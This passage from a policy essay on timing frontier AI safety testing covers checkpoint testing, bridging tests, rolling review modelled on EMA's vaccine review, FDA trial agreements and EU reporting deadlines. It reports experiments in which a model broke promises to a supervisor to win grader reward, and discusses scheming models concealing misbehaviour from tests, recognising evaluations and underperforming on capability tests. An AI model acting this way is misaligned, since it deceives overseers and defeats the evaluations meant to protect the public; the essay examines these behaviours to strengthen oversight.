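The researchers then used documents about honesty. In one version of the beliefs, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when trained to believe the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when trained to believe the grader rewards honesty |
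|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one when honesty seemed to earn the reward, but more than twice as often when finishing the task seemed to earn it. A bridging test of honesty could therefore be misleading. If the final model detects that the test is about honesty, it may look better than the checkpoint even though it has become less trustworthy in other situations.

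Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the change either. In separate tests of reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late checkpoints wrote about their graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

These numbers may not apply to released models. The o3 run had no safety training, which developers normally add before release. The experiments covered only coding and a few related dilemmas, and the fine-tuning may have had side effects. For example, both sets of honesty documents made the early checkpoint keep its promise more often than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right one, but it did poorly with a model trained to please users. The experiment is good evidence that continued training can change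 a tendency a great deal, but a developer can't use it to predict how much its own model will change in the last month.

Checkpoint testing saves less time on safeguards, because the developer still has to test the complete set with the final model. But engineers can build safeguards before the capability results arrive if they design them for the most dangerous result the developer considers plausible.

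### Whether checkpoints reveal what a final model hides

Although a checkpoint is an imperfect substitute for the final model, supporters of third-party training-run assessments argue that it is the better one to test for some dangers. In these assessments, an outside group studies how a model developed. It can test checkpoints, inspect the training data and scoring systems, or review how the developer responded to warning signs.

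The argument concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model would pass the final tests only if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody understood its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. Supporters say a model is unlikely to meet both conditions when it first starts scheming, because it would probably misjudge when someone was watching and would have to work through unfamiliar plans in writing.

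Further training could then remove the evidence without removing the goal. When developers penalise the misbehaviour they can see, the model may learn to misbehave only where they can't see it. Training the model to use fewer words can remove reasoning that it no longer needs to write down. Developers who find alarming passages may also add training data with more acceptable reasoning, which changes the model's writing but may not change its behaviour.

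A fault found in a checkpoint may still matter even if it doesn't appear in the final model, because the model may have learned to conceal it. If a final test can easily rule the fault out, as with insulting users, there is a persuasive argument that it no longer matters, since only the released model can harm the public.

A second reply is that scheming might not be visible at any stage. A model might never write its plans down, or it might acquire a tendency to scheme in a form that current tests can't recognise. Supporters accept this possibility. Nobody has a confirmed example of a frontier model that developed this way, so evaluators can't measure how often their tests would catch one.

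The available evidence partly supports the argument. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 openly speculated about what a grader would check, and that unwritten reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. Both findings fit the idea that a tendency may be easier to see early in training. But Anthropic detected the unwritten reasoning by examining the model's internal activity, and if such methods become dependable, testers could use them on the final model too. The o3 results also complicate the argument. The early checkpoint was much less sensitive to the grader than the late one, so an assessor who looked only at the early checkpoint would have missed most of the problem.

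This is a better argument for testing throughout training than for replacing the final test. In their shorter account, Højmark and colleagues also call for auditing checkpoints during training. These audits needn't delay a release, because they can run alongside training, but they bring it forward only if reviewers let the results replace a later step.

Confidentiality is also a practical obstacle. Large quantities of a model's raw reasoning could help a competitor copy the model, and training methods are among a company's most valuable secrets. Outsiders could begin by examining old training runs or the data used between two nearby checkpoints. Deeper inspection is easier for assessors who work inside the company, as Apollo Research has begun to do at OpenAI.

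### Dangers before release

Early tests also matter because a model can do harm before the public has it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) criticises safety policies that focus on the moment of release. METR compares them to crash tests for cars, which make sense because most of the danger begins when customers drive the cars. But before a powerful AI model is released, outsiders may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may act against its developers' wishes while working inside the company. METR therefore asks developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum.

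The Frontier Model Forum gives similar advice on timing. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so developers can address it closer to release. They should check earlier for the ability to act autonomously or deceive, and for abilities that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated attacker stole the model.

The case for early testing is stronger for internal use than for public release. Staff are about to use the checkpoint itself, so it is the right model to test, and no bridging test is necessary until the company replaces it with a newer version. For public release, the result has to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet.

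Early tests could take effort away from the final ones, but METR doesn't propose cutting back final testing. It considers testing before release likely to be necessary but insufficient, and also wants stronger security, internal monitoring and public disclosure. Tests alone would not prevent the theft of a trained model, which remains worth stealing even if the company stops using it.

A developer that tests before internal use will have evidence it can reuse for the release, and it can give this evidence to reviewers as it arrives, which may reduce the work left at the end. But the standard for letting monitored employees use a checkpoint is lower than the standard for releasing it to millions of outside users, so the developer has to keep the two decisions separate.

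### A worked example of the time saved and the dangers missed

The hypothetical schedule can illustrate the downside of checkpoint testing. Suppose the final model has a 5% chance of having a particular danger, and a full test on that model would detect the danger 90% of the time. The chance of releasing the model with the danger undetected is then 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

If the developer's own staff, who already have access, finish the four weeks of capability tests on a checkpoint before training ends, the model can be released 8 weeks after training instead of 11. Once training ends, outside testers still need two weeks to get access and one week to agree on the tests. Then come a one-week bridging test, two weeks of safeguard tests and two weeks of review.

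If one-fifth of dangers arise after the checkpoint, the 5% divides into a 4% chance of a danger that was already present and a 1% chance of one that appeared later. The full test misses a tenth of the first group, which leaves a 0.4% chance of an undetected danger. If the bridging test finds half of the second group, it leaves another 0.5%. Testing the checkpoint therefore saves three weeks but brings the total risk to 0.9%, nearly double the original.

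In general, keep p and s as they were for a full test of the final model. If a is the share of dangers that arises after the checkpoint and b is the share of those that the bridging test finds, then

chance of releasing an undetected danger = p[(1 − a)(1 − s) + a(1 − b)].

The increase over a full final test is p × a × (s − b). It is zero if nothing dangerous arises late or if the bridging test is as good as the full one. The formula holds if the full test works as well on the checkpoint as on the final model and the bridging test finds none of the dangers the full test missed.

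| Share of dangers arising after the checkpoint | Share of those the bridging test finds | Chance of releasing an undetected danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 20% | None | 1.4% |
| 40% | 50% | 1.3% |

The bridging test makes a large difference for one week of work. Without it, the release would come after seven weeks with a 1.4% risk. Using a later checkpoint also helps, but some of the full tests may then still be running when training ends.

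The three-week saving depends on the bridging test not triggering a retest. If it does, and the full capability tests take another four weeks, the release comes after 12 weeks, one week later than under the original plan. With a 15% chance of a retest, the average is 8.6 weeks. The developer saves time on average if the chance of a retest is below 75%, but it can't promise customers the earlier date.

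A developer that has kept old checkpoints can roughly estimate a and b by running the same tests on them and on the models it later released, then counting how often a dangerous ability appeared in between and how often a quick comparison would have caught it. The estimates would be best for common skills, such as finding software flaws. For a rare ability, such as giving decisive help with a new biological weapon, there may be no past case to count, so the developer would have to rely on a wide margin or test the final model in full.

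## Submitting safety evidence in parts during training

A developer that tests checkpoints has evidence early, but its reviewers may still receive all of it at the end. In a rolling review, the developer submits each part of the evidence when it is ready, and reviewers assess it before the rest arrives. Rolling review doesn't require checkpoint testing. For example, a developer could test only the final model but submit its training plan and safeguard design months earlier.

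Medicines regulators have used rolling review for years. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, published a dated record of its 2020 review of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine.

### How EMA reviewed a vaccine in rounds

Normally, a company gives EMA all its data at once, in a formal application. In a rolling review, EMA's committee on human medicines evaluates study data as it arrives, before the company applies. When EMA announced that it had started a rolling review of this vaccine, it cautioned that it couldn't yet reach a conclusion on safety and effectiveness because much of the evidence was still to come.

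The dates below come from EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021), Comirnaty being the vaccine's brand name.

| Round | New evidence | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October to 6 November | Non-clinical data, from laboratory and animal studies | First interim opinion | 31 days |
| 7 to 30 November | Quality data, on how the companies make and check the vaccine | Questions to the companies and a second interim opinion | 23 days |
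| 1 to 21 December | The formal application, including clinical trial data | Opinion in favour of authorisation | 20 days |

Filip Josephson and Jean-Michel Race were the vaccine's lead assessors throughout. In the first round, Josephson circulated a report after 16 days. The two assessors circulated a joint update six days later, a pandemic task force discussed it the next day, and the committee adopted its interim opinion on 6 November. The company submitted the quality data the same day. The second round was similar but also involved a working party of specialists in biological medicines.

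Manufacturing raised the most awkward questions. EMA's *Quality rolling review CHMP overview and list of questions* (2020) is 81 pages long. In 2021 the BMJ, a medical journal, reported from leaked documents that one concern was whether the factories were making the same product that trial volunteers had received. About 78% of the RNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, was intact in the trial batches, but only about 55% was intact in some of the first commercial batches. Nobody was sure how much the difference mattered.

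Because EMA raised these questions in November, the companies could work on them before the final round. Inspectors also assessed two American sites remotely between 20 November and 2 December. The working party on biological medicines still met three more times in December and heard an oral explanation from the company. According to *COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), a notice from the law firm Walder Wyss, EMA's committee also asked for more data and, after receiving them, set its decision meeting for 21 December. The European Commission authorised the vaccine within hours of the committee's opinion. The Commission had been expected to take two more days, according to the pharmaceutical news service Scrip (2020).

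The authorisation was conditional, so the companies could sell the vaccine while they supplied the missing evidence. They had until July 2021 to explain more fully how two of the fats that enclose the RNA were made and checked, with interim reports due in January and April. The final report on the main trial wasn't due until December 2023.

### How much time the rounds saved

On 1 December, EMA (2020) said that it could decide within weeks only because it had already reviewed some of the data during a rolling review. Its standard timetable allows up to 210 days, not counting pauses while a company answers questions. Rolling review explains only part of the difference, because EMA was also working at an emergency pace, holding extraordinary meetings and accepting some evidence later.

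Judging by the dates, rolling review probably saved roughly 11 to 54 days. This assumes that EMA would otherwise have started everything on 1 December and worked at the same speed. If it had assessed the three sets of data one after another, the opinion would have come 54 days later, in mid-February. If it had assessed them all at once, it would have finished when the longest round did, and the opinion would have come 11 days later.

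The rounds were slower than planned, taking 31 and 23 days. Fierce Biotech's *BioNTech, Pfizer start rolling EMA approval filing for COVID-19 vaccine* gave two weeks as the typical length of a cycle. The rounds also made more work for the reviewers, who wrote a first report and a joint update in each one and so went through the cycle three times. Comparing average approval times across medicines wouldn't show the effect of rolling review, because regulators tend to offer it for urgent products, which also get more staff and attention.

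The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a weaker version, called rolling submission. A company with a promising drug for a serious condition can send in finished sections of its application before the rest. This saves time only if the FDA reviews those sections early, which it doesn't promise to do, and the deadline for its decision is set from the day the application is complete. Pfizer and BioNTech, which used this route for full American approval of the same vaccine, completed their application on 18 May 2021. The FDA approved it 14 weeks later, on 23 August.

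### Five parts of the evidence for an AI model

A rolling review of a frontier model could divide the evidence into five parts. One part would contain the training plan, along with threat models that describe who might use the model to cause harm and how. The other four would cover capability results from checkpoints, the safeguard design, the final tests, and the plan for monitoring the model after release. The final tests would include the bridging test and attacks on the assembled safeguards.

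The main difficulty is deciding when a later change makes an earlier part unreliable, so that reviewers have to reopen it. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Part | When the developer submits it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| Training plan and threat models | Before post-training starts | New kinds of training tasks, a much longer run, or a route to harm that the plan left out |
| Checkpoint results | As each study finishes | A bridging test that exceeds its trigger, new tools, or a longer context window |
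| Safeguard design | When engineers have settled it | Capabilities beyond those the design assumed, a replaced classifier, or a different group of users |
| Final test results | After training ends | Any further change to the model or its safeguards |
| Monitoring plan | In draft during training, complete before release | New product features, limits on what the developer can log, or a serious incident |

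Suppose a developer adds a large set of programming tasks a month before the end of training. Reviewers would reopen the training plan and ask whether the threat model for hacking still holds. They would also reopen the checkpoint's hacking results, since the model may now be better at finding software flaws. The biology results could stand unless the bridging test showed a change. The safeguard design could also stand if engineers had built it for a model better at hacking than the checkpoint. If the developer had instead only replaced a classifier, all the capability results would stand, but testers would have to attack the safeguards again.

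To apply such rules, reviewers need to know which conclusions rest on which evidence. A safety case can record this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. For an AI model, the main claim might be that the public can use it without an unacceptable risk of biological attack. Narrower claims, each with its own test results, would support the main one, for instance that the classifiers stop nearly all requests for help with a weapon. If a classifier changes, reviewers can trace which claims depend on it and check those again.

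Developers already have rules of this kind for released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, commits it to updating a model's safety report if the reasons for accepting the risk have been "materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses of the model in OpenAI's products, and a serious incident. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold.

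"Materially" leaves a lot to the developer's judgment. That may work for a released model that changes every few weeks, but a model in training changes all the time. If every change reopened every part, reviewers would have to do the whole review at the end, but a developer allowed to decide case by case would be tempted to leave parts closed as the launch approached. For evidence that is a test score, a numerical trigger like the one for a bridging test can determine whether to reopen the part, but a person still has to decide for threat models and monitoring plans.

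### The effect on the invented schedule

In the invented schedule, review and decision take the last two of the eleven weeks. Reviewers who have already judged the earlier parts only need to read the final results and check that their earlier conclusions still hold. If this takes one week, the model is released after ten weeks. Checkpoint testing brought the release forward to week eight, and adding rolling review would bring it forward to week seven.

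A late change might force the reviewers to take the full two weeks. If the chance of that is one in four, the average saving is about five days. The worst case is better than for checkpoint testing, where a failed bridging test could make the release later than originally planned. Submitting evidence in parts could also make the release later than planned if reopening a part meant running new tests as well as rereading old results.

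The extra work falls on the reviewers, and few people are qualified to do it. Starting early means they spend some of their time on training runs that the developer later abandons. In a hypothetical example, a single review at the end takes 20 reviewer-days, while a rolling review takes 15 during training and 10 afterwards. If the developer abandons one run in four, the early work averages 20 days per released model. This brings the total to 30 days, 50% more than a single review.

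### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The nearest existing practice is inside OpenAI. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

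*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines. The documents cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it, and monitors it. For training, the team must look for faulty tasks that a model could cheat on, and check whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert from the monitoring system within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

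After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check that it is valid. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. According to 卜, the company was still putting these guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

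This resembles a rolling review in that people judge evidence during training and revisit their judgment when something changes. But the reviewers are deciding whether a run can safely continue, and finding that it can doesn't show that the public can safely use the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case to deployment in a given context. For example, proof that a sandbox has no route to the internet is vital during training but almost irrelevant once a model has millions of users online. Release reviewers could, however, reuse the evidence of how the model behaved when it recognised a test, as well as the records of its sessions, which OpenAI wants to store in a form that nobody can alter.

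A safety case for training can also delay release. If the run waits a week for approval, every later step moves back a week, unless the team writes the case while engineers are still preparing the run.

### Reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice

The EU has the most detailed external rules on when developers hand over safety evidence. They are in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, whose AI Office receives the developers' reports. The table gives the main deadlines as published in July 2025.

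| What the developer provides or does | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, describing its general approach to risk | Confirmed within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Model Report, with the risk assessment and safeguards for one model | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer provides an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirming the update |
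| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after learning of the incident, depending on the harm |
| Further incident reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |

*The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists the code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if someone dies, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

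The AI Office therefore receives information at several points, but most of the evidence on a particular model arrives in one report around the time of release. The chapter asks for lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training, but developers don't have to submit each result as they get it. The interim report comes closest to submission in parts. In it, the developer explains why it considers the release justified and how the model changes the wider risks. The detailed documentation follows later, so the public may be using a model for up to three weeks before the AI Office has seen the full evidence.

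In Europe, submitting safety evidence to the AI Office earlier, through a rolling review, wouldn't bring a release forward, because developers don't need the office's approval to release a model. It would improve assurance by giving officials more time to raise concerns before the public had access. It could also save time if the law began to require approval.

Frequent releases also affect when reports are updated. OpenAI decides every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids writing a report that will soon be out of date. But the older model may remain in use after the newer one is released, and the newer model's report won't necessarily cover the older one.

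### Where the comparison with vaccines breaks down

The vaccine's formula stayed the same throughout EMA's review, so the animal studies EMA assessed in October still applied to the product in December. But a model's weights change with every step of training, so an early result is closer to a study of a previous vaccine candidate, which may be informative but can't settle whether the new one is safe.

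A vaccine can also change when its formula doesn't, as the batches with less intact RNA show. EMA compared those batches with the old ones, much as a bridging test compares a final model with a checkpoint. But chemists know which properties of a vaccine to compare, and they can measure the share of intact RNA directly. Nobody has a similar list of properties for a neural network. Two versions of a model can get the same scores on every test and still behave differently in a situation no one thought to test.

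The evidence also arrives in a different order. EMA received the clinical trial data, the most important evidence for its decision, last, and those trials tested the vaccine itself. In the AI version, the slow studies with human participants come early and test a checkpoint, while the final model may get only a week of automated questions. Reviewers of an AI model would therefore rely on their early conclusions much more than EMA did. If the developer can't run the most important studies on the final model, it should at least run them last, on the latest checkpoint it can.

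Rolling review transfers best to the parts of the safety evidence that don't depend on the model's exact weights. Reviewers can judge a threat model, the logic of a safeguard design or the staffing of a monitoring team months ahead, and their conclusions will usually still hold after more training. They can also find gaps while there is time to fix them, as the EMA did with manufacturing, and this helps even when the release date stays the same.

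### Reviewers who become committed to the project

Reviewers may find it hard to reject a model they have followed for months. They have already accepted several parts of the evidence, and rejecting the model at the end would suggest that they missed something earlier. They may also have grown to like the developer's staff or feel responsible for the launch date. EMA's two lead assessors worked on the vaccine review from October to December, but the dates don't show that this affected their judgment.

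Safety cases may add to the problem. One objection in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, an online discussion, is that asking people to argue that a model is safe encourages motivated reasoning rather than an objective assessment of risk. Joshua Clymer, a researcher quoted there, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. He found that working on them drew attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen once a model is widely used. Both could be right, and much depends on whether anyone is assigned to argue against the safety case.

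The loss could outweigh the benefit of releasing a week sooner. In the earlier example, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and tests find the danger 80% of the time. If reviewers dismiss one warning in ten because they are committed to the project, the risk of releasing a dangerous model rises from 2% to 2.8%.

A developer or regulator could bring in a fresh reviewer for the final decision. If this person caught half of the dismissed warnings, the risk would fall to 2.4%. EMA had some similar protection, because the full committee made the decision rather than the lead assessors, a peer reviewer received the assessors' reports, and a separate drug safety committee gave its advice three days before the end. OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes serve a similar purpose, but they all come from employees of the company that wants to release the model.

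A new reviewer knows less about the model and needs time to read the file, which could use up the week that the rolling review saved. To avoid this, the new reviewer could read the earlier parts in the last weeks of training, without joining the discussions about them. The original reviewers are more likely to notice an odd result because they have watched the model for months. It makes sense to keep them as advisers, let the new reviewer decide, and put the dismissed warnings and the reasons for dismissing them at the top of the file.

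## Agreeing the tests and pass marks in advance

A fresh reviewer can correct for colleagues who have become committed to a project, but may still end up arguing over whether a score is bad enough to delay the release. The argument is harder to settle once everyone has seen the score and knows which standard would allow the launch. To avoid it, a developer and its reviewers can agree on the tests, and possibly the pass marks, while the model is still in training. In the invented schedule, this removes the week they would otherwise spend settling these after training, so release comes after ten weeks instead of eleven.

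The FDA has made agreements of this kind with drug companies since the late 1990s, under a procedure called special protocol assessment.

### How the FDA agrees to a trial's design

Before a company spends years on a drug trial, it wants to know that the regulator will accept the trial's design. Companies had complained that a change of staff or opinion at the FDA could bring new requirements long after a trial had started. The lawyers Valentine and Varond (2016) explain in *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* that Congress created the special protocol assessment procedure in response.

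The company, known as the sponsor, submits the plan for a single trial with specific questions about it. According to the FDA's guidance on the procedure, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the sponsor should justify its choice of patients, dose and endpoints (the outcomes the trial will measure). It should also describe the statistical analysis, including how it will handle missing data. The sponsor must normally have met the FDA already to discuss the trial, and the trial can't have started.

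The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If it needs advice from outside experts, it replies within 45 days of getting that advice. A sponsor that revises its plan during the review without being asked usually restarts the 45-day period. The FDA recommended applying at least 90 days before the trial, but Valentine and Varond advise applying much earlier because negotiations can be long. If the two sides can't agree, the sponsor can still run the trial, and the FDA will judge the results when it gets them.

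An agreement commits the FDA to the critical parts of the design, such as the endpoints and the planned analysis. It doesn't guarantee approval, even if the trial goes exactly to plan, because the FDA still judges the whole application. The FDA is also no longer bound if the sponsor substantively changes the trial without the FDA's consent.

Once the trial has begun, the U.S. Code allows changes to the agreement only if the sponsor consents in writing or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides that "a substantial scientific issue" has come to light since testing began. The issue must be essential to determining whether the drug is safe or effective. The FDA's examples include data that cast doubt on an agreed endpoint, new safety concerns, and false or missing information from the sponsor. Between 1997 and 2016, the agency's drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements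 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them.

### The agreement the FDA rescinded in 2013

One of the rescinded agreements was with Amarin, a small drug company that makes Vascepa, a purified fish-oil product. In July 2009 the FDA agreed to the design of Amarin's ANCHOR trial. It tested whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins for their cholesterol. Doctors wanted to lower triglycerides in these patients mainly to prevent heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Counting such events takes years, so ANCHOR used the triglyceride level as a surrogate, a quicker measurement used in place of the outcome that matters.

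Vascepa lowered triglycerides as hoped, and Amarin applied for approval in February 2013. But confidence in triglycerides as a surrogate for cardiovascular events was falling. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015), a sworn statement by the director of the FDA office responsible, describes three large trials of other drugs, whose results came out in March 2010, December 2011 and March 2013. In all three, adding the drug to a statin lowered triglycerides but didn't significantly reduce cardiovascular events. The last trial had more than 25,000 patients.

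In October 2013, the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 against approving the new use before REDUCE-IT ended. REDUCE-IT was another Amarin trial, which counted cardiovascular events directly. The FDA rescinded the ANCHOR agreement later that month and refused the application in 2015. Amarin (2013) estimated that it needed over $100 million more to complete REDUCE-IT, and warned that this might be difficult without the sales it had expected from the new use.

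Amarin did complete the trial. Among its 8,179 patients, those who took Vascepa had a 25% lower risk of the events the trial counted. In December 2019 the FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk, as The Hospitalist reported. This doesn't show that the FDA was wrong in 2013, because other drugs had lowered triglycerides without protecting patients, so ANCHOR couldn't show whether Vascepa would.

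Amarin's complaint about the timing is stronger. The first of the three trials reported eight months after the agreement, but the FDA rescinded the agreement only after Amarin had finished ANCHOR and applied for approval. Rosebraugh explains that the FDA was waiting for the later trials before deciding whether to withdraw approval for similar uses of drugs already on sale. Under the agency's 2018 guidance, staff should inform a sponsor of a rescission as early as possible.

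The case suggests that these agreements hold when a regulator merely changes its mind, but not when new evidence shows that a trial measured the wrong thing. This is a serious limitation for AI because many tests of dangerous capabilities use surrogates. Testers can't ethically find out whether a model helps someone build a real biological weapon, so they use virology questions or exercises with harmless materials. If researchers learned that high scores on those questions didn't predict success in a laboratory, or that low scores didn't rule it out, reviewers would need to reconsider any agreement based on them.

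### What an agreement for an AI model would contain

Developers' published safety policies are mostly too vague to serve as agreements. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because the companies used words like "severe" in their thresholds without giving a way to measure them. Several companies also judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

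An agreement would have to be much more specific. The table gives an invented example for hacking ability.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A small criminal group uses the model to break into a hospital's network |
| Test sets | 200 tasks that the developer has seen and 200 secret tasks of similar difficulty |
| Effort to bring out abilities | At least two engineers for two weeks, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse |
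| Compute and tools | Up to 50 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts per task, and standard hacking software |
| Thresholds | 30% and 50% of the secret tasks solved |
| Response to each result | Below 30%, ordinary safeguards; from 30% to 50%, stronger monitoring; above 50%, vetted users only until stronger safeguards pass their own tests |
| Expiry date | After six months, or earlier if a model solves 90% of the secret tasks |

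The agreement should specify the testing effort and computing allowance because scores depend on both. It should set a minimum for effort and let testers do more, since attackers won't respect a limit.

Developers most often leave open how they will respond to each result. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing thresholds, so that if a measure of danger reaches a certain level, a measure of the safeguards must also reach a set level. In the example, a model that solves over half the tasks might need classifiers that stop 99% of hacking requests in a separate test. Many companies instead promise to develop safeguards later, or say they "may consider" a pause.

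These agreements should expire much sooner than those in medicine. Amarin's agreement was more than four years old when the FDA rescinded it, whereas a six-month agreement could cover three major OpenAI releases at the company's 2026 pace. An agreement that covered a period rather than a single model would also reduce the work. If each model needed its own agreement and reviewers took 45 days to reply, as the FDA does for trials, a company releasing every two months would have to submit its next plan within about two weeks of each launch.

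### Agreeing on methods without agreeing on pass marks

A developer and its reviewers can agree on the methods (the threat model, test sets, effort and computing allowance) and leave the pass marks (the thresholds and responses) open. In the invented schedule, the week saved comes entirely from agreeing on the methods, because testers can start once they know what to run. Agreeing on pass marks could prevent a dispute during the final review, but the schedule doesn't include time for one.

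Methods are also easier to settle early than what the results will imply. People can agree that a set of hacking tasks is realistic and that ten attempts are enough, even if they don't know how much damage a model that solves half of them could do. In the ANCHOR case, the FDA accepted that Amarin had run the trial properly and that triglycerides had fallen, but it no longer accepted that the fall implied a lower risk of heart attacks.

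If pass marks aren't agreed in advance, a developer can respond to a worrying score by raising the threshold for danger. One compromise is to bind both the developer and the reviewers to the test methods, but only the developer to the pass marks. The developer would have to respond as promised when a model reached a threshold, while reviewers could still object to a model below it if they had new evidence. This would leave the developer less certain about its release date. A drug sponsor is in a similar position, because it gets agreement on its trial but no promise of approval.

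### What the agreement adds to speed and safety

On its own, this design is of limited use, because the two sides could save the same week by discussing the tests during the two weeks when engineers set up access for outside testers. Agreeing during training becomes more valuable if access is also ready when training ends, because the discussion would then be the first thing holding up the tests. It also helps with checkpoint testing, which can't start until testers know what to run. Checkpoint testing and rolling review together brought release forward to week seven, and agreeing on the tests in advance would bring it forward to week six.

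The effect on safety may matter more. In the earlier example of a developer that acted on three out of four warnings, the chance of releasing a dangerous model was 4%. If agreeing its responses in advance led the developer to act on nine out of ten, the chance would fall to 2.8%. Even if fixing the tests in advance made them worse, so that they found 70% of dangers rather than 80%, the chance would be 3.7%. The agreement would make releases riskier only if the tests found fewer than about 67% of dangers.

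Agreeing the tests and pass marks in advance depends on the developer keeping its promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. A developer gains little protection from an agreement it can rewrite alone. Under the FDA's procedure, a sponsor needs the agency's written consent to change the terms after the trial begins.

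### How agreed tests can become less useful

Tasks that challenged the best model in January may be too easy by June. If a new model solves 95% of them, testers know that it has passed the threshold but not by how much, so the result doesn't help engineers decide how strong the safeguards should be. Testers can prepare a harder set in advance and use it whenever a score exceeds, say, 90%. In the invented schedule, using the harder set causes no delay if its tasks are automated and take a few days, because the study with human participants is still running. A second human study could add four weeks.

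Developers may also train towards the tests. With most benchmarks this raises the score, but a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. It might train the model to fail or refuse the kinds of tasks the developer has seen, and leave the same ability intact on other tasks. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat, for example if engineers use the known tasks to check whether their safety training is working.

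Secret tasks can reveal the problem. Suppose a model solves 30% of the 200 tasks known to the developer and 50% of the 200 secret ones. If the two sets are equally hard, chance would almost never produce such a large gap. An outside group can write the secret tasks during training, so they needn't delay the release. But once testers run a task on the developer's computers, it may appear in the developer's records. Testers can't safely treat it as secret for the next model, so somebody has to pay for new ones.

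A model may recognise that it is taking a test even if the questions were kept secret, because a new question can still look like a test question. Testers can make this less likely by using realistic material, such as the recorded programming sessions that OpenAI replays with new models. The agreement can also define when a result is inconclusive, for instance if the model mentions being tested in more than 5% of its transcripts. This rule would miss a model that recognises the test without saying so. Checking the transcripts might take a few days, which would delay release if done after the last test. Repeating an inconclusive test could take another week.

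Finally, an agreed list of tests covers only the dangers its writers had thought of. Most companies' policies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, according to Stelling and colleagues. An agreement could reserve a fifth of the testers' time for free exploration, in which they follow up whatever seems odd about the model. In the invented schedule, testers could do this while the human study finishes, without adding any delay. But exploration uses expert time, and if the total budget is fixed, the planned tests will get less of that time.

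### Reopening the agreement

There has to be a way to reopen the agreement, because exploration is of little use if no one can act on the findings. But if reviewers can reopen it whenever they feel uneasy, the developer can't rely on it. Drug companies have complained about this. Valentine and Varond thought that the FDA, through the examples in its draft guidance, seemed to claim "nearly unlimited discretion" to rescind agreements, and the biotechnology industry group BIO (2016) asked the agency to describe more fully what it meant by a substantial scientific issue.

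A clause for AI could list the acceptable reasons:

- testers find a serious route to harm that the threat models left out
- new evidence shows that a test doesn't track the danger it is supposed to measure
- the model or its tools differ from what the developer described
- the developer gave false or incomplete information.

The reviewers would have to give their reasons in writing and reopen only the affected tests. The developer should get a chance to respond, as drug sponsors do at a meeting with the FDA. If this took a week and happened in one release out of ten, the average saving from the whole design would fall from seven days to about six. Any new tests would take longer, but testers would need to run them with or without an agreement.

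Reviewers would probably use the clause more often than the FDA uses its exception. Medical researchers have had decades to learn which endpoints predict real benefits, and the FDA still rescinded about one agreement in a hundred. There is very little comparable evidence linking AI test scores to actual harm.

### The classified American benchmark

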